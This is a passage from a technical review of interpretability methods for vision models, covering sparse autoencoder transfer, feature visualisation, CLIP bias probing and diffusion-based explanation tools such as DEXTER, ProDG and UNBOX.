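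This limitation affects one of their main conclusions. They used PatchSAE to compare CLIP with MaPLe, a version adapted to new tasks by adding learned tokens without changing the original weights. On ten of eleven tasks, nearly the same features were active before and after adaptation, so they concluded that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to new classes. The exception was EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where an average of 4.1 features per class went from inactive to highly active in one half of the classes. A dictionary trained on the original CLIP with ImageNet photographs can detect changes in the features it has, but it might miss a concept that appeared only after adaptation, so the conclusion is more convincing for tasks with ordinary photographs than for satellite images.

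Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) measured transfer in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. They used ImageNet to train dictionaries on the CLS vectors of DINOv2 and CLIP, and on the equivalent vectors of a ResNet that had itself been trained on ImageNet. They then trained one linear classifier on the dictionary features and another on the original vectors, again with ImageNet, and tested both on new collections labelled with ImageNet's classes.

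| Test images | DINOv2: original vectors | DINOv2: dictionary features | CLIP: original vectors | CLIP: dictionary features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 83.23% | 83.84% | 79.67% | 81.85% |
| New photographs | 75.00% | 75.46% | 70.16% | 72.54% |
| Pencil sketches | 62.18% | 63.38% | 53.50% | 53.83% |
| Unusually hard photographs | 58.19% | 61.83% | 42.07% | 39.56% |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.15% | 66.31% | 57.54% | 55.77% |

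Sparse autoencoders had mixed effects on accuracy with unfamiliar images, although Olson and colleagues conclude that they improve generalisation. For DINOv2, accuracy rose on three of the four new collections and fell by almost nine points on the fourth, which contains paintings, cartoons and sculptures. For CLIP, it rose on two and fell on two. The pattern isn't explained by how much the images differ from ordinary photographs, since both models did slightly better on pencil sketches.

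The ResNet's dictionary reduced accuracy on every collection, although it was the only one trained on the same images as its model. Matching the training data therefore doesn't guarantee good transfer. The researchers attribute this to the ResNet's features being highly specific to ImageNet. This specificity also made its activations very easy to reconstruct, while those of CLIP and DINOv2 were harder at first.

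The improvements don't show that the dictionaries are complete either. Every test used ImageNet's classes, so a dictionary with no features for memes or computer screenshots would score just as well. Olson and colleagues suggest that training the dictionary on ImageNet may itself make ImageNet's classes easier to predict, and that the classifiers trained on the original vectors might improve with more tuning.

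*Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* tests the effect of the training images more directly. LoRA fine-tunes a model with little compute by adding small matrices to its weights. The study compares the original CLIP with a general-purpose dictionary, the fine-tuned CLIP with the same dictionary, and the fine-tuned CLIP with a dictionary trained on its new domain. As the images became less like ImageNet photographs, the general-purpose dictionary's reconstructions got worse, accuracy after reconstruction dropped, and its features became less selective for particular classes. Retraining the dictionary on the new domain recovered much of the loss.

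However, the new dictionary learned both from different images and from the activations of a different model, because fine-tuning had altered CLIP. Training another dictionary on the fine-tuned model with the general-purpose images would separate the two effects. The study also warns that, after such a shift, ordinary scores can overstate how clear a feature's meaning is. These scores are based on the images that activate the feature most, so they may not reflect its weak activation on many others.

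Other recent work does not settle whether dictionaries transfer to other datasets. Colin and colleagues trained their DINOv3 dictionary on ImageNet and did not test it on images from elsewhere. Chiaburu and colleagues trained separate dictionaries for DINOv2, a standard ViT and SigLIP on each of three datasets (bird photographs, 100 ImageNet classes, and Caltech-101, which contains everyday objects), and tested each dictionary only on the dataset it was trained on. The dictionaries reconstructed 89% to 99% of the variation in the activations. But when a language model described a feature from some images and predicted its activations on others, the average correlation with the true activations was only 0.02 to 0.43. Low reconstruction error, even on images from the training dataset, is therefore poor evidence that people can understand the features.

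### Training on a model's own output

Researchers can avoid choosing a substitute dataset for a language model by training the dictionary on text the model generates. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) did this in *FaithfulSAE*. They gave the model only the marker that begins a text, sampled the first token from the model's predicted probabilities, and continued from there. A model trained to predict text learns much of the distribution of its training data, so its output can serve as a sample of that data. They generated between 58 million and 180 million tokens per model.

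Each dictionary was trained twice with different random starting values, and a feature counted as shared if the other run had a matching feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For Pythia 2.8B, whose training data is public, the two dictionaries trained on text from that data shared 29% of their features. Dictionaries trained on three collections of instructions and answers, which look unlike the model's training data, shared between 13% and 22%. For the smaller Pythia 1.4B, the training data's advantage over two of these collections was only about 0.1 percentage points, which is far too small to be meaningful with two runs.

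Dictionaries trained on the Pile, a large public collection of web and other text, were more stable than those trained on text the model itself generated in all five models. Dictionaries trained on FineWeb, a collection of web text, were more stable in four of the five. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what the models know, and that the generated texts began with too narrow a range of first tokens.

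Self-generated text did better on other measures. In 12 of 18 comparisons, simple classifiers worked best with dictionaries trained on it. These dictionaries also had fewer "fake features", which activate on more than 10% of random token sequences, in five of seven models. The two exceptions were the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, so the web text in the comparison closely matched their real training data. That is some evidence for using the original data when it is available. The study didn't check whether people could interpret individual features.

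An image encoder can't generate a dataset in this way. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so drawing one token after another produces a text. CLIP's image encoder maps an image to a vector and gives no probabilities for images, so there is nothing to draw from. Turning vectors back into images wouldn't solve this, because the analyst would first need to know which vectors the training images produced and how often. MAE, which fills in hidden patches, is a little closer to a generator, but it needs the visible part of an image to start from and returns a single prediction for the rest.

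The images have to come from a source other than the encoder. A diffusion model can generate many, but they follow the distribution of its own training data rather than the encoder's. Optimising images from noise until they produce chosen activations in the encoder depends less on outside photographs, but someone has to choose those activations. A third option is to follow the published method for collecting the training data. An analyst of DINOv2 could repeat its developers' image search on a public web crawl, which should produce a collection fairly close to the missing one. For CLIP, LAION is already a rough equivalent. None of these options has the main attraction of FaithfulSAE, which is that the sample comes from the model under study.

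The test for fake features is easier to adapt to images. An analyst could feed the encoder random pixels or shuffled patches and count the dictionary features that activate on more than 10% of these inputs. A high count would be a warning sign, though the threshold would need adjusting for images.

### Dictionaries also differ between random seeds

Sparse autoencoders start from random values set by a seed number, and different seeds can produce different dictionaries even from identical data. So if a dictionary trained on LAION and another trained on ImageNet share only a third of their features, the difference in images may not be the reason.

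In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured how many features recur when an autoencoder for CLIP or DINOv2 is retrained on the same data. They trained each type of autoencoder three times on the same ImageNet photographs. In a ReLU dictionary of 12,288 features for CLIP, only about 4,000 had close matches in the other two runs (average cosine similarity above 0.7). One would therefore expect two ImageNet dictionaries to share about a third of their features.

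The problem is partly due to the encoder, which has to find the right feature activations in a single step. Choi and colleagues replaced it with a procedure that searches for the best activations for each vector separately. About 9,000 features then recurred, but training was slower. On artificial data with known features, methods that produced more consistent dictionaries also came closer to the true dictionary (a correlation of 0.90). Standard autoencoders recovered the true features less well when there were more of them and when some were much rarer than others. Rare features are also the most likely to be missing from substitute images, so the two problems will often occur together.

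Dictionaries sometimes differ only in how finely they divide a concept. A ReLU dictionary had one feature for beer bottles, while the new method produced five, including separate ones for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Both can be reasonable descriptions of the same activations.

To measure the effect of the images, an analyst needs at least two runs on each dataset. The quantity of interest is

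$$\Delta = \bar{S}_{\text{same data}} - \bar{S}_{\text{different data}},$$

where $\bar{S}$ is the average similarity between two dictionaries. If two ImageNet runs share 33% of their features, two LAION runs also share 33%, and an ImageNet run and a LAION run share 30%, the change of images accounts for three percentage points. The other 67% would have differed anyway. An analyst who has images from both sources can also compare reconstruction errors directly. A dictionary that rebuilds LAION activations badly on every seed, while LAION dictionaries rebuild them well, is missing something, however its individual features happen to be arranged.

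Dead or missing features can have other causes. *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry* reports on 64 very small ViTs trained on traffic signs. The strength of weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small during training, had the most influence on how well sparse autoencoders worked. When it was below about 0.01, the autoencoders kept reusing the same small set of features. An analyst who sees this in a downloaded model might wrongly blame the substitute images.

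A dictionary may also miss properties that are visible in its training images. Klotz and colleagues trained dictionaries for CLIP on bird photographs labelled with details such as breast pattern. Even the best small groups of features matched these labels much less well than classifiers trained directly on CLIP's activations did, so the dictionaries captured only part of the information in those activations.

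### Dictionaries for medical models

Choi and colleagues list scientific and medical data among the current uses of sparse autoencoders, but confidential training data makes these autoencoders harder to check in medicine. For a model like UNI, which was pre-trained on proprietary tissue slides, an outside analyst would have to train the autoencoder on other slides and couldn't measure its error on the original ones.

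The analyst could estimate the size of the problem with Phikon, whose training slides, from the Cancer Genome Atlas, are public. They would train one dictionary on Phikon's activations for those slides and another on its activations for slides from a different hospital, repeat each with several seeds, and compare how well the dictionaries reconstruct activations for Atlas slides that were in neither training set. If the dictionaries trained on the other hospital's slides did much worse, that would be a reason to distrust substitute dictionaries for UNI too, although UNI is a different model with different training data. ImageNet photographs would probably be a worse substitute, since the general-purpose CLIP dictionary performed worse on images unlike ImageNet's.

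A clinic that uses RETFound has an easier task because it can train the dictionary on its own patients' photographs, which can also serve as a probe set. *IRIS* trained each dictionary on 256 photographs, which suggests that a small archive may be enough for a narrow question. But a dictionary trained on a few hundred photographs would probably have no feature for a disease that none of the patients had, even if RETFound learned to recognise that disease from Moorfields' images.

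## Optimising images to activate a feature or match a text

An analyst without suitable images can try to generate one. Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, starts with random noise and changes the pixels until the image strongly activates a chosen feature. The procedure needs only the model's weights, so if RETFound has a feature for a disease that none of a clinic's patients had, signs of the disease might still appear in the optimised image. But the result also depends on how the analyst keeps the image plausible.

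### The objective and the steps

Let $a(x)$ be the feature's activation on image $x$, and let $R(x)$ be a penalty that grows as the image looks less like a natural one. The analyst looks for

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\; \big[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. The search proceeds in small steps. The analyst runs the current image through the network and calculates how a slight change in each of its 150,528 numbers would change the objective. Every number then moves a little in the direction that raises it:

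$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[a(x)-\lambda R(x)\big].$$

Optimising an image works like ordinary network training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) took 1,000 optimisation steps for each image in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*.

Without a penalty, the result usually looks like static, even when it activates the feature strongly. Networks react to fine pixel patterns that people barely notice, and following the gradient produces them. A common remedy is to penalise total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Analysts can also shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the feature after these changes get stronger. They can also represent the image as a sum of waves and favour the coarse ones. The most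 restrictive option is to search only among images that a generator such as a diffusion model can produce.

### Choosing units in a vision transformer

Most of these techniques come from work on convolutional networks, where the usual target is a channel, a pattern detector that the network applies across the whole image. A ViT has no channels of this kind. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, instead took the same entry $i$ from the vector of every patch $p$ in layer $\ell$ and maximised the sum:

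$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x} \sum_{k}\Big[\sum_{p} f_{\ell,i,p}\big(A_k(x)\big) - \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}\big(A_k(x)\big)\Big].$$

The paper prints the total variation term with a plus sign but describes it as a penalty. Each $A_k$ is a random alteration that shifts the image by up to 32 pixels in each direction, rescales and offsets each colour channel, and adds noise to every pixel. Every step uses eight of these alterations. The standard deviation of the noise falls from 0.5 to zero over 400 steps. One image takes at most 90 seconds on a single graphics card.

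The optimised images depended heavily on which units Ghiasi and colleagues targeted. Targeting entries of the keys, queries or values produced fine, noisy patterns that looked much the same in early and deep layers, but targeting the 3,072 neurons of the feed-forward part produced recognisable pictures. Their explanation is that each entry in the shorter, 768-entry vectors has to represent several concepts, while the expanded layer has enough neurons to represent them separately. The pictures are consistent with this explanation, but Ghiasi and colleagues didn't test it separately.

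In a standard ViT, the optimised images progressed from edges and textures in early layers to whole objects in late ones. The method was also applied to 38 models, including variants such as DeiT and Swin. For most of these, the evidence that it works consists of example images rather than measurements.

Ghiasi and colleagues paired every visualisation with ImageNet photographs. In CLIP, they found features that seem to respond to broad themes. The optimised image for one deep feature resembled skulls and tombstones, and the photographs that activated it most included zombies and bloody weapons. Another feature's optimised image resembled a disco ball, while its photographs showed loudspeakers, a record player and a performer. A third feature's optimised image showed a crowd of people, but its photographs suggested that it responds to many copies of any object. Names based only on the optimised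 images would have been too narrow for these features.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, object to the added noise. They found that removing or reducing it made the images unintelligible, and argue that so much noise makes the method effectively a random search. That seems too strong, since every step still follows the gradient and the noise is gone by the end. But if an image makes sense only with one particular noise setting, that setting partly determines what the image shows.

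### Fixing the frequency spectrum

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of the noise by using the standard wave-based method to maximise each of a ViT's ImageNet class scores. The resulting images had far more energy in fine detail than photographs do. They didn't see this in older convolutional networks such as VGG, but the standard method also failed on a modern one, so the problem isn't specific to transformers.

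Their method, MACO, uses the fact that each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. People recognise objects mainly from the phase. MACO fixes the magnitudes $r$ and optimises only the phases $\varphi$:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big), \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\big|\mathcal{F}(x)\big|.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves, and $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of natural images. The optimiser can't add fine detail beyond the fixed amount, so MACO needs no penalty term, and the only random alterations it needs are cropping and noise.

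MACO is only partly data-free because its magnitudes come from photographs. According to *Feature Accentuation* (2024), a study that adapts MACO to modify existing images, the original magnitudes were the average over ImageNet's training set. The dependence is weak because an average spectrum records how much coarse and fine detail photographs contain but not what they show. *Feature Accentuation* instead takes the spectrum from the single image being modified. A formula might also work. The power in natural images falls roughly as $1/f^2$, where $f$ is the frequency, so $r$ could be proportional to $1/f$. This would remove the last use of photographs, but it would need testing. For retinal photographs or tissue slides, ImageNet's spectrum may be the wrong one, and a clinic could compute its own from a few images.

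Fel and colleagues showed 500 MACO images to six other ImageNet classifiers. When the images were made from a ViT, the other classifiers recognised the intended class in 48% to 84% of them, compared with 25% to 62% for the standard method. The images were optimised for output classes, whose meaning is already known, so the test doesn't show how well MACO reveals the meaning of an unknown feature inside the network.

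Making the images more plausible also has drawbacks. On FlexiViT, a ViT that accepts different patch sizes, leaving out the cropping and noise raised the average class score from about 5 to 11.7 but made the images less natural. Fel and colleagues add that a feature the model uses wrongly may respond to something outside the natural spectrum, which MACO would hide. MACO might also hide what a CLIP feature for barcodes or screen patterns responds to.

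### Making images that match a text

With CLIP, the target can be a sentence, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a feature first. Kazemi and colleagues maximised the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the prompt's vector:

$$\max_x\; \cos\big(V(A(x)),\,T(p)\big) - \alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x) - \beta\lVert x\rVert_1,$$

where $V$ is the image encoder, $T$ the text encoder, $p$ the prompt and $A$ a random alteration. (The paper leaves the signs of the penalties to the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$.) They optimised each image for 3,400 steps, starting at 64 by 64 pixels and raising the resolution to 128 and then 224. Most of the images came from a Base ViT.

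Many of the images matched elaborate prompts, including a panda as a mad scientist mixing chemicals. Besides the successful student, the researchers tested which gender the images showed for different jobs and social statuses, using 100 images per prompt. Every nurse, midwife and kindergarten teacher was shown as a woman, while firefighters, builders and mechanics were nearly all men. At least 96% of the images were classified as men whether the prompt described a person with a low-paying job, a person with a high-paying job or a thief. So part of the effect may be a general tendency to draw a man when the prompt doesn't specify a gender, rather than a stereotype about status.

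For explicit content, they made 100 images for each of nine celebrity names and counted those that an automatic safety filter flagged. They compared OpenAI's CLIP with two models of the same architecture trained on LAION data. The averages are:

| Training data | Flagged images per 100, five women | Flagged images per 100, four men |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's unreleased collection | 66.2 | 14.0 |
| LAION, two billion pairs | 17.2 | 10.5 |
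| LAION, 400 million pairs | 36.8 | 11.0 |

Individual results vary a lot around the averages. One actress's name produced 9 flagged images with OpenAI's model and 50 with the model trained on 400 million LAION pairs.

Kazemi and colleagues also suggest that more training data leads to better images. They compared three CLIP models with convolutional image encoders, trained on 400 million, 15 million and 12 million image-text pairs, and the model trained on the most pairs produced the best images. But the three datasets also differ in content and selection method, and three models are too few to separate these factors. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, found that some CLIP models produce particularly bad images for no obvious reason, so a poor image is weak evidence of a small training set.

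### From the images to the missing data

Kazemi and colleagues infer that OpenAI's collection probably contains a considerable amount of explicit material. A stronger version of the inference, about what the collection paired with what, would run:

1. Optimising an image to match a prompt produces content that the prompt doesn't mention.
2. The content appears because the model represents it as similar to the prompt, and not because of how the optimiser works.
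3. The model represents it that way because of the training data, and not because of the training objective.
4. The training data therefore paired such content with captions like the prompt.

Many different images match a prompt about equally well, and the optimisation method determines which of them the analyst sees. Fort and Whitaker built an image as a sum of layers, ranging from a single pixel to 224 by 224 pixels, and optimised all the layers together. This gave coherent pictures with a natural $1/f^2$ spectrum, without estimating one from photographs. Optimising the pixels directly for the same kind of CLIP objective gave noise. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) likewise reports mainly noise from ordinary CLIP, but recognisable content from versions trained to resist small, misleading changes to the pixels.

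Kazemi and colleagues optimised an image to match the prompt "a beautiful landscape". The words closest to the prompt's vector were all harmless, such as "scenic" and "mountains", but those closest to the image's vector were mostly obscene insults. The image had picked up associations that the prompt didn't have, which may be partly due to the optimisation.

Optimisation also exaggerates small differences in similarity. Suppose CLIP's similarity to "a successful student in university" is 0.31 for the best picture of a man and 0.30 for the best picture of a woman. A perfect optimiser would produce a picture of a man every time, even if the training photographs of students were split almost evenly between men and women. The 98% that Kazemi and colleagues found is therefore not an estimate of the share of men in the data.

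The comparison of three models is better evidence because the method and architecture were the same for all three. Differences in the rate of flagged images must therefore come from something else, most likely the data, though training details may also have differed.

The training objective can create associations that don't come from the training data. Optimising an image to match "a big dog chasing a small kitten" with CLIP produced a big kitten chasing a small dog. This doesn't imply that OpenAI's training data contains many images like this. The swap probably occurred because CLIP learns to pick the right caption for an image from a batch of captions, which it can usually do without attending to word order.

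### Bias in models with known training data

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) measured how known training data relates to bias in models. It used automatic tools to find the people in the dataset and label their apparent gender and ethnicity, which gave about 200 million usable detections. It then counted how often each gender appeared in images whose captions mentioned particular categories. A linear fit on these counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models trained on the dataset.

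This supports the claim that such associations come largely from the data, but it also shows that inferring the data from the associations is uncertain. If the figure is a share of variance and the fit has a single predictor, the same share applies when estimating the counts from the bias. The errors in those estimates would have a standard deviation 55% to 63% as large as that of the counts. For OpenAI's CLIP, the analyst would also have to assume that the relationship found in LAION holds for a different dataset.

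*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. It measured how closely each model linked groups of people, and things such as flowers and insects, with pleasant or unpleasant words and images. The choice of dataset best predicted these associations, while architecture, model size and dataset size had no significant effect. But all the models learned by matching images with captions, so the comparison can't show how much that objective contributes.

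A bias score can't identify a dataset either. Compared with models trained on CC12M, those trained on OpenAI's collection scored 0.35 higher and those trained on LAION data scored 0.33 higher. But the two sources differed widely in the explicit images Kazemi and colleagues obtained. The studies don't conflict, because they measured different things. Very different collections can evidently produce similar bias scores.

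The inference is therefore reasonable only for broad claims, such as that OpenAI's collection contained explicit images.

### Do people learn more from photographs?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked people which of two photographs more strongly activated a unit in Inception V1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Participants who first saw optimised images were right 82% of the time, compared with 92% for those who first saw strongly and weakly activating photographs. Guessing would give 50%. Participants were also faster and more confident with photographs.

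Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with nine models and found the same advantage in every model where they compared photographs with optimised images. For two convolutional networks, they also made the task slightly harder by choosing less extreme photographs to judge. Accuracy with optimised images then fell almost to chance. They tested two ViTs with photographs but not with optimised images, because they objected to the noise in Ghiasi and colleagues' method.

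Fel and colleagues included a ViT in a test with 174 participants, who saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and had to choose the one that activated an output unit more. Across three networks, participants who saw MACO's images chose significantly better than those who saw the standard method's images. The latter group did not do significantly better than participants who saw no images. The ViT was the hardest of the three to predict. The study had no group that saw natural exemplars, so it can't show whether MACO's images help as much as they do.

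In the experiments where photographs were more helpful than optimised images, the exemplars and the photographs to be judged both came from ImageNet. This is the best case for exemplars, and it doesn't apply when an analyst's probe set differs from the model's real inputs. Photographs also usually show several things at once. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that the exemplars for a feather feature would be full of birds, so beaks, claws and blue sky would be equally good guesses. An optimised image could in principle show feathers alone.

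### Misleading visualisations

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered networks so that their visualisations showed whatever the researchers wanted. They added a small classifier to Inception V1 that distinguishes photographs from images being optimised, with 99.49% accuracy on a held-out test. Each output unit behaved as before on photographs but carried a different signal for optimised images, so its visualisation could show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly identical visualisations, with no change in accuracy.

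A developer who keeps a model's training data private could manipulate its optimised images, which matters for anyone auditing the model. Geirhos and colleagues cite work that manipulates exemplars too.

Their test of an unaltered Inception V1 is more relevant to everyday use. They visualised output classes and compared the activations these images produced in earlier layers with those produced by photographs. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, a class's visualisation produced activations no more similar to those from photographs of that class than to those from photographs of other classes. An image can therefore activate the right output through different processing from that used for photographs, and would then be a poor guide to how the network processes photographs. The test covered one convolutional network and one visualisation method, so the figures may differ for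 a ViT or for MACO.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that a feature's highest and lowest points don't determine its behaviour elsewhere. Guessing halfway between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. For any other rule based only on the extreme images and their activations, there is a neural network on which its largest error is at least that big. No such rule can therefore guarantee a smaller error for every network, but visualisations can still be useful in practice, as the 82% in Borowski and colleagues' experiment shows. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses but not to confirm them.

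### When there are no natural exemplars

That advice is harder to follow without exemplars, since the usual way to check a hypothesis is to look at photographs that activate the feature. Comparing activations can't replace this check, because optimised images usually activate features much more strongly than photographs do, even when the photographs include the training data. So if an optimised image activates a feature ten times as strongly as anything in ImageNet, that does not show that ImageNet lacks the feature's real trigger.

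Repeating the optimisation with different methods is more informative. If MACO, Fort and Whitaker's layers, and Ghiasi and colleagues' settings all produce the same shape, no single method is likely to have caused it. The analyst still has to test the shape on images that the optimiser didn't make. For example, if all three methods produce what looks like a company logo newer than ImageNet, the analyst can paste the real logo into ordinary photographs, paste other logos into the same places, and compare the feature's activations. If only the matching logo activates the feature, that is good evidence of a trigger that no search through ImageNet could have found. If none of the logos does, the feature may respond to something else in the optimised images, or the images may be artefacts, and the analyst can't tell which from the visualisations alone.

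## Generating images that activate a feature with diffusion models

An optimiser that can change every pixel can easily produce implausible images. The analyst can narrow the search to images that an existing diffusion model can generate, keeping that model's weights fixed. The diffusion model then replaces the missing dataset as a source of plausible images.

A diffusion model is trained to predict the noise that has been added to an image, so it can start with pure noise and remove a little at a time until a picture appears. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX also take a prompt, which a text encoder turns into vectors that influence every step. The whole calculation is differentiable, so an analyst can feed the generated image into a vision model and compute how a small change to the prompt, the starting noise or a partly denoised image would change a feature's activation.

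Most methods adjust the prompt and run the generator as usual. EnergyDPS (2026) instead pushes the image towards increasing the feature's activation at every denoising step, without using a prompt.

### Optimising the prompt

In *Diffexplainer*, Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024) replaced some words of the prompt with vectors that an optimiser can change freely. They looked for the prompt $t$ that gives the highest average activation:

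$$t^{*} = \arg\max_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[a(G(z,t))\big].$$

Here $G$ is the generator, $z$ the starting noise and $a$ the activation. The method draws new noise at every optimisation step, because otherwise the prompt would suit only one noise pattern. The objective has no penalty for unnatural images, since the generator is supposed to prevent them.

For CaffeNet, an early convolutional classifier, the images generated for "bee" showed flowers without bees, and those for "dog sled" showed dogs, snow and trees without a sled. An older method that used a GAN, an earlier type of image generator, still produced bees. Pennisi and colleagues argue that the GAN could show only what its training data contained. Stable Diffusion has the same limitation, although its training data is far broader. The flower images are good evidence that flowers alone can make CaffeNet predict "bee", but they don't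 show that bees have no effect on the prediction.

The researchers also asked 100 computer science students to rate how closely generated images resembled the highlighted parts of real photographs, for features of a ResNet-50 trained to resist small changes to its input. DiffExplainer's images scored 3.08 out of 5, compared with 2.40 for images made by changing pixels directly. The researchers also tested automatically whether the images for a class's five most important features contained the object itself. When people had labelled all of a class's features as part of the object, or all as incidental, the results mostly agreed with the labels. When a class had both kinds of feature, agreement fell to about 50%, roughly what guessing would achieve.

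Pennisi and colleagues blame the human labels, which relied on heatmaps. But they optimised each image to activate both the feature and the class, so the class may have determined what appeared in the image.

The optimised vectors usually match no actual words. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) makes the prompt readable by having the language model BERT fill the blanks in a fixed sentence. The optimiser changes a few vectors placed before the sentence, which steer BERT's choice of words. A second training signal favours the words that have given the best results so far, without which the search is unstable.

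They tested prompts from four sources on 30 ImageNet classes. For each class they generated 100 images and counted how many the classifier recognised.

| Source of the prompt | Classes with incidental features | Classes with features of the object |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | 43.1 | 86.4 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 |
| DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 |

DEXTER was clearly better than using the class name as the prompt for classes where the model relies on incidental features such as the background. For other classes, the class name worked almost as well. This comparison is of little use for a model such as DINOv2, because its internal features have no names to use as prompts.

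Using words also has a drawback. When 100 people compared the two methods' images with the highlighted parts of photographs, they tended to prefer DEXTER's for meaning and context but DiffExplainer's for shape, texture and colour.

Carnemolla and colleagues then used DEXTER's words to correct biased classifiers. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, most waterbirds appear over water, and a classifier that learns this shortcut does badly on the exceptions. Retraining with groups based on DEXTER's words raised accuracy on the worst group from 62.6% to 90.5%. In CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and few blond people were men, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.7% to 91.3%. Retraining with the true group labels gave similar results (89.9% and 90.0%), so the words evidently identified the right shortcuts. No images were needed to find the words, but the whole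 dataset was used to form the groups and retrain.

DEXTER can also write a report on a classifier's biases by captioning 50 generated images and asking a language model to summarise the captions. For classifiers that estimate age from faces, these reports had an average similarity of 0.90 to reports based on the training images. But the score was also high for classifiers trained on balanced data, and the paper includes no comparison with reports on the wrong classifier. Some of the similarity may reflect that both reports describe faces of the same age. Most of DEXTER's published measurements are on convolutional classifiers, though a comparison of bias reports includes an ImageNet ViT.

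### Rotating the feature space

In *ProDG*, Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026) optimised the features as well as the prompts. They took the activations $\Phi(x)$ from the end of a classifier and multiplied them by a rotation matrix $U$, which gives new channels $Z = U\Phi(x)$. At the position where channel $c$ is most active, its purity is

$$\mathrm{purity}(x;U,c) = \frac{Z_c}{\lVert Z\rVert}.$$

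For example, if an image gives the activations 3 and 4 in two channels, the length of the activation vector is 5 and the purity of the first channel is 0.6. Rotating the axes so that the first one points along this vector changes the activations to 5 and 0 and the purity to 1.

ProDG generates images with FLUX. It starts with prompts made from the classifier's class names and gives each channel the name whose images activate it most purely. It then alternates between updating $U$ with the prompts fixed and updating the prompts with $U$ fixed. Extra terms keep each prompt near its class name and make the images for a channel differ.

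The rotation leaves the classifier's outputs unchanged, because multiplying the last layer's weights by $U^{\top}$ cancels it. This holds for any rotation, including a random one, so it doesn't show that the new channels mean anything, although Borycki and colleagues present it as a guarantee of faithfulness.

The rotation $U$ also depends on the generator, because ProDG fits it to images from FLUX, much as a sparse autoencoder fits its features to its training images. This dependence should do less harm to a rotation than to a sparse autoencoder, because a rotation keeps every direction of the original space. If FLUX could not draw writing, the rotated space would still contain the classifier's direction for writing, but that direction might be spread across several channels.

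In a user study on ImageNet, participants chose which of two sets of generated examples better matched an input image. One set came from the class names that activated the channels most, and the other from random class names. Participants chose correctly 73% of the time. The paper lists 57% for EPIC and 59% for InfoDisent, which both take their examples from real photographs.

The three figures may not be comparable. If each question had two options, the reported p-values imply roughly 80 answers for ProDG and more than 500 for EPIC. The paper does not give the number of participants. When people ranked the three methods directly, the average ranks were close, at 1.85 for ProDG, 1.95 for InfoDisent and 2.20 for EPIC.

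Borycki and colleagues used the convolutional classifiers ResNet, DenseNet and ConvNeXt, and Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows, but no plain ViT. ProDG scores a channel's importance by averaging its activation over all positions in the image and multiplying by the class weight. Many ViTs classify from the CLS token rather than from this average, so ProDG would need changes before it could explain them.

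### Searching without gradients

Some classifiers are available only through an online service that returns class probabilities, so an analyst has neither the training data nor the weights and can't calculate gradients. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the gradient with a language model that rewrites the diffusion model's prompt.

UNBOX starts its search with the prompt "a picture of a random object". FLUX generates an image from the prompt, and the classifier returns its probability for the target class. One language model then receives a short text stating whether the probability is rising or falling and how large the next change should be. It suggests edits to the prompt, and a second language model makes them. UNBOX also stores the best prompts, generates an image from each of their words separately, and keeps the five highest-scoring words. The search stops when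 the classifier has recognised ten images in a row, or after 1,000 steps. Each step takes 15 seconds on two high-end graphics cards, so a full search takes about four hours per class.

The tests used 30 ImageNet classes and two classifiers, a ResNet50 and a plain Base ViT with 16-pixel patches. Carnemolla and colleagues measured how similar the five best words were to the class name:

| Method | What it needs | ResNet50 | ViT |
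|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | Weights and images | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| WWW | Weights and images | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| DEXTER | Weights | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| UNBOX | Class probabilities | 0.64 | 0.49 |

When the researchers compared each method's words with class names, UNBOX did best on the ViT, which is impressive given how little it needs. Random words scored 0.03. However, CLIP-Dissect and WWW describe individual neurons, so the researchers had to combine several neurons' labels to get five words for a class. When they compared the words with validation photographs instead, WWW scored 0.63 on the ViT and UNBOX scored 0.43.

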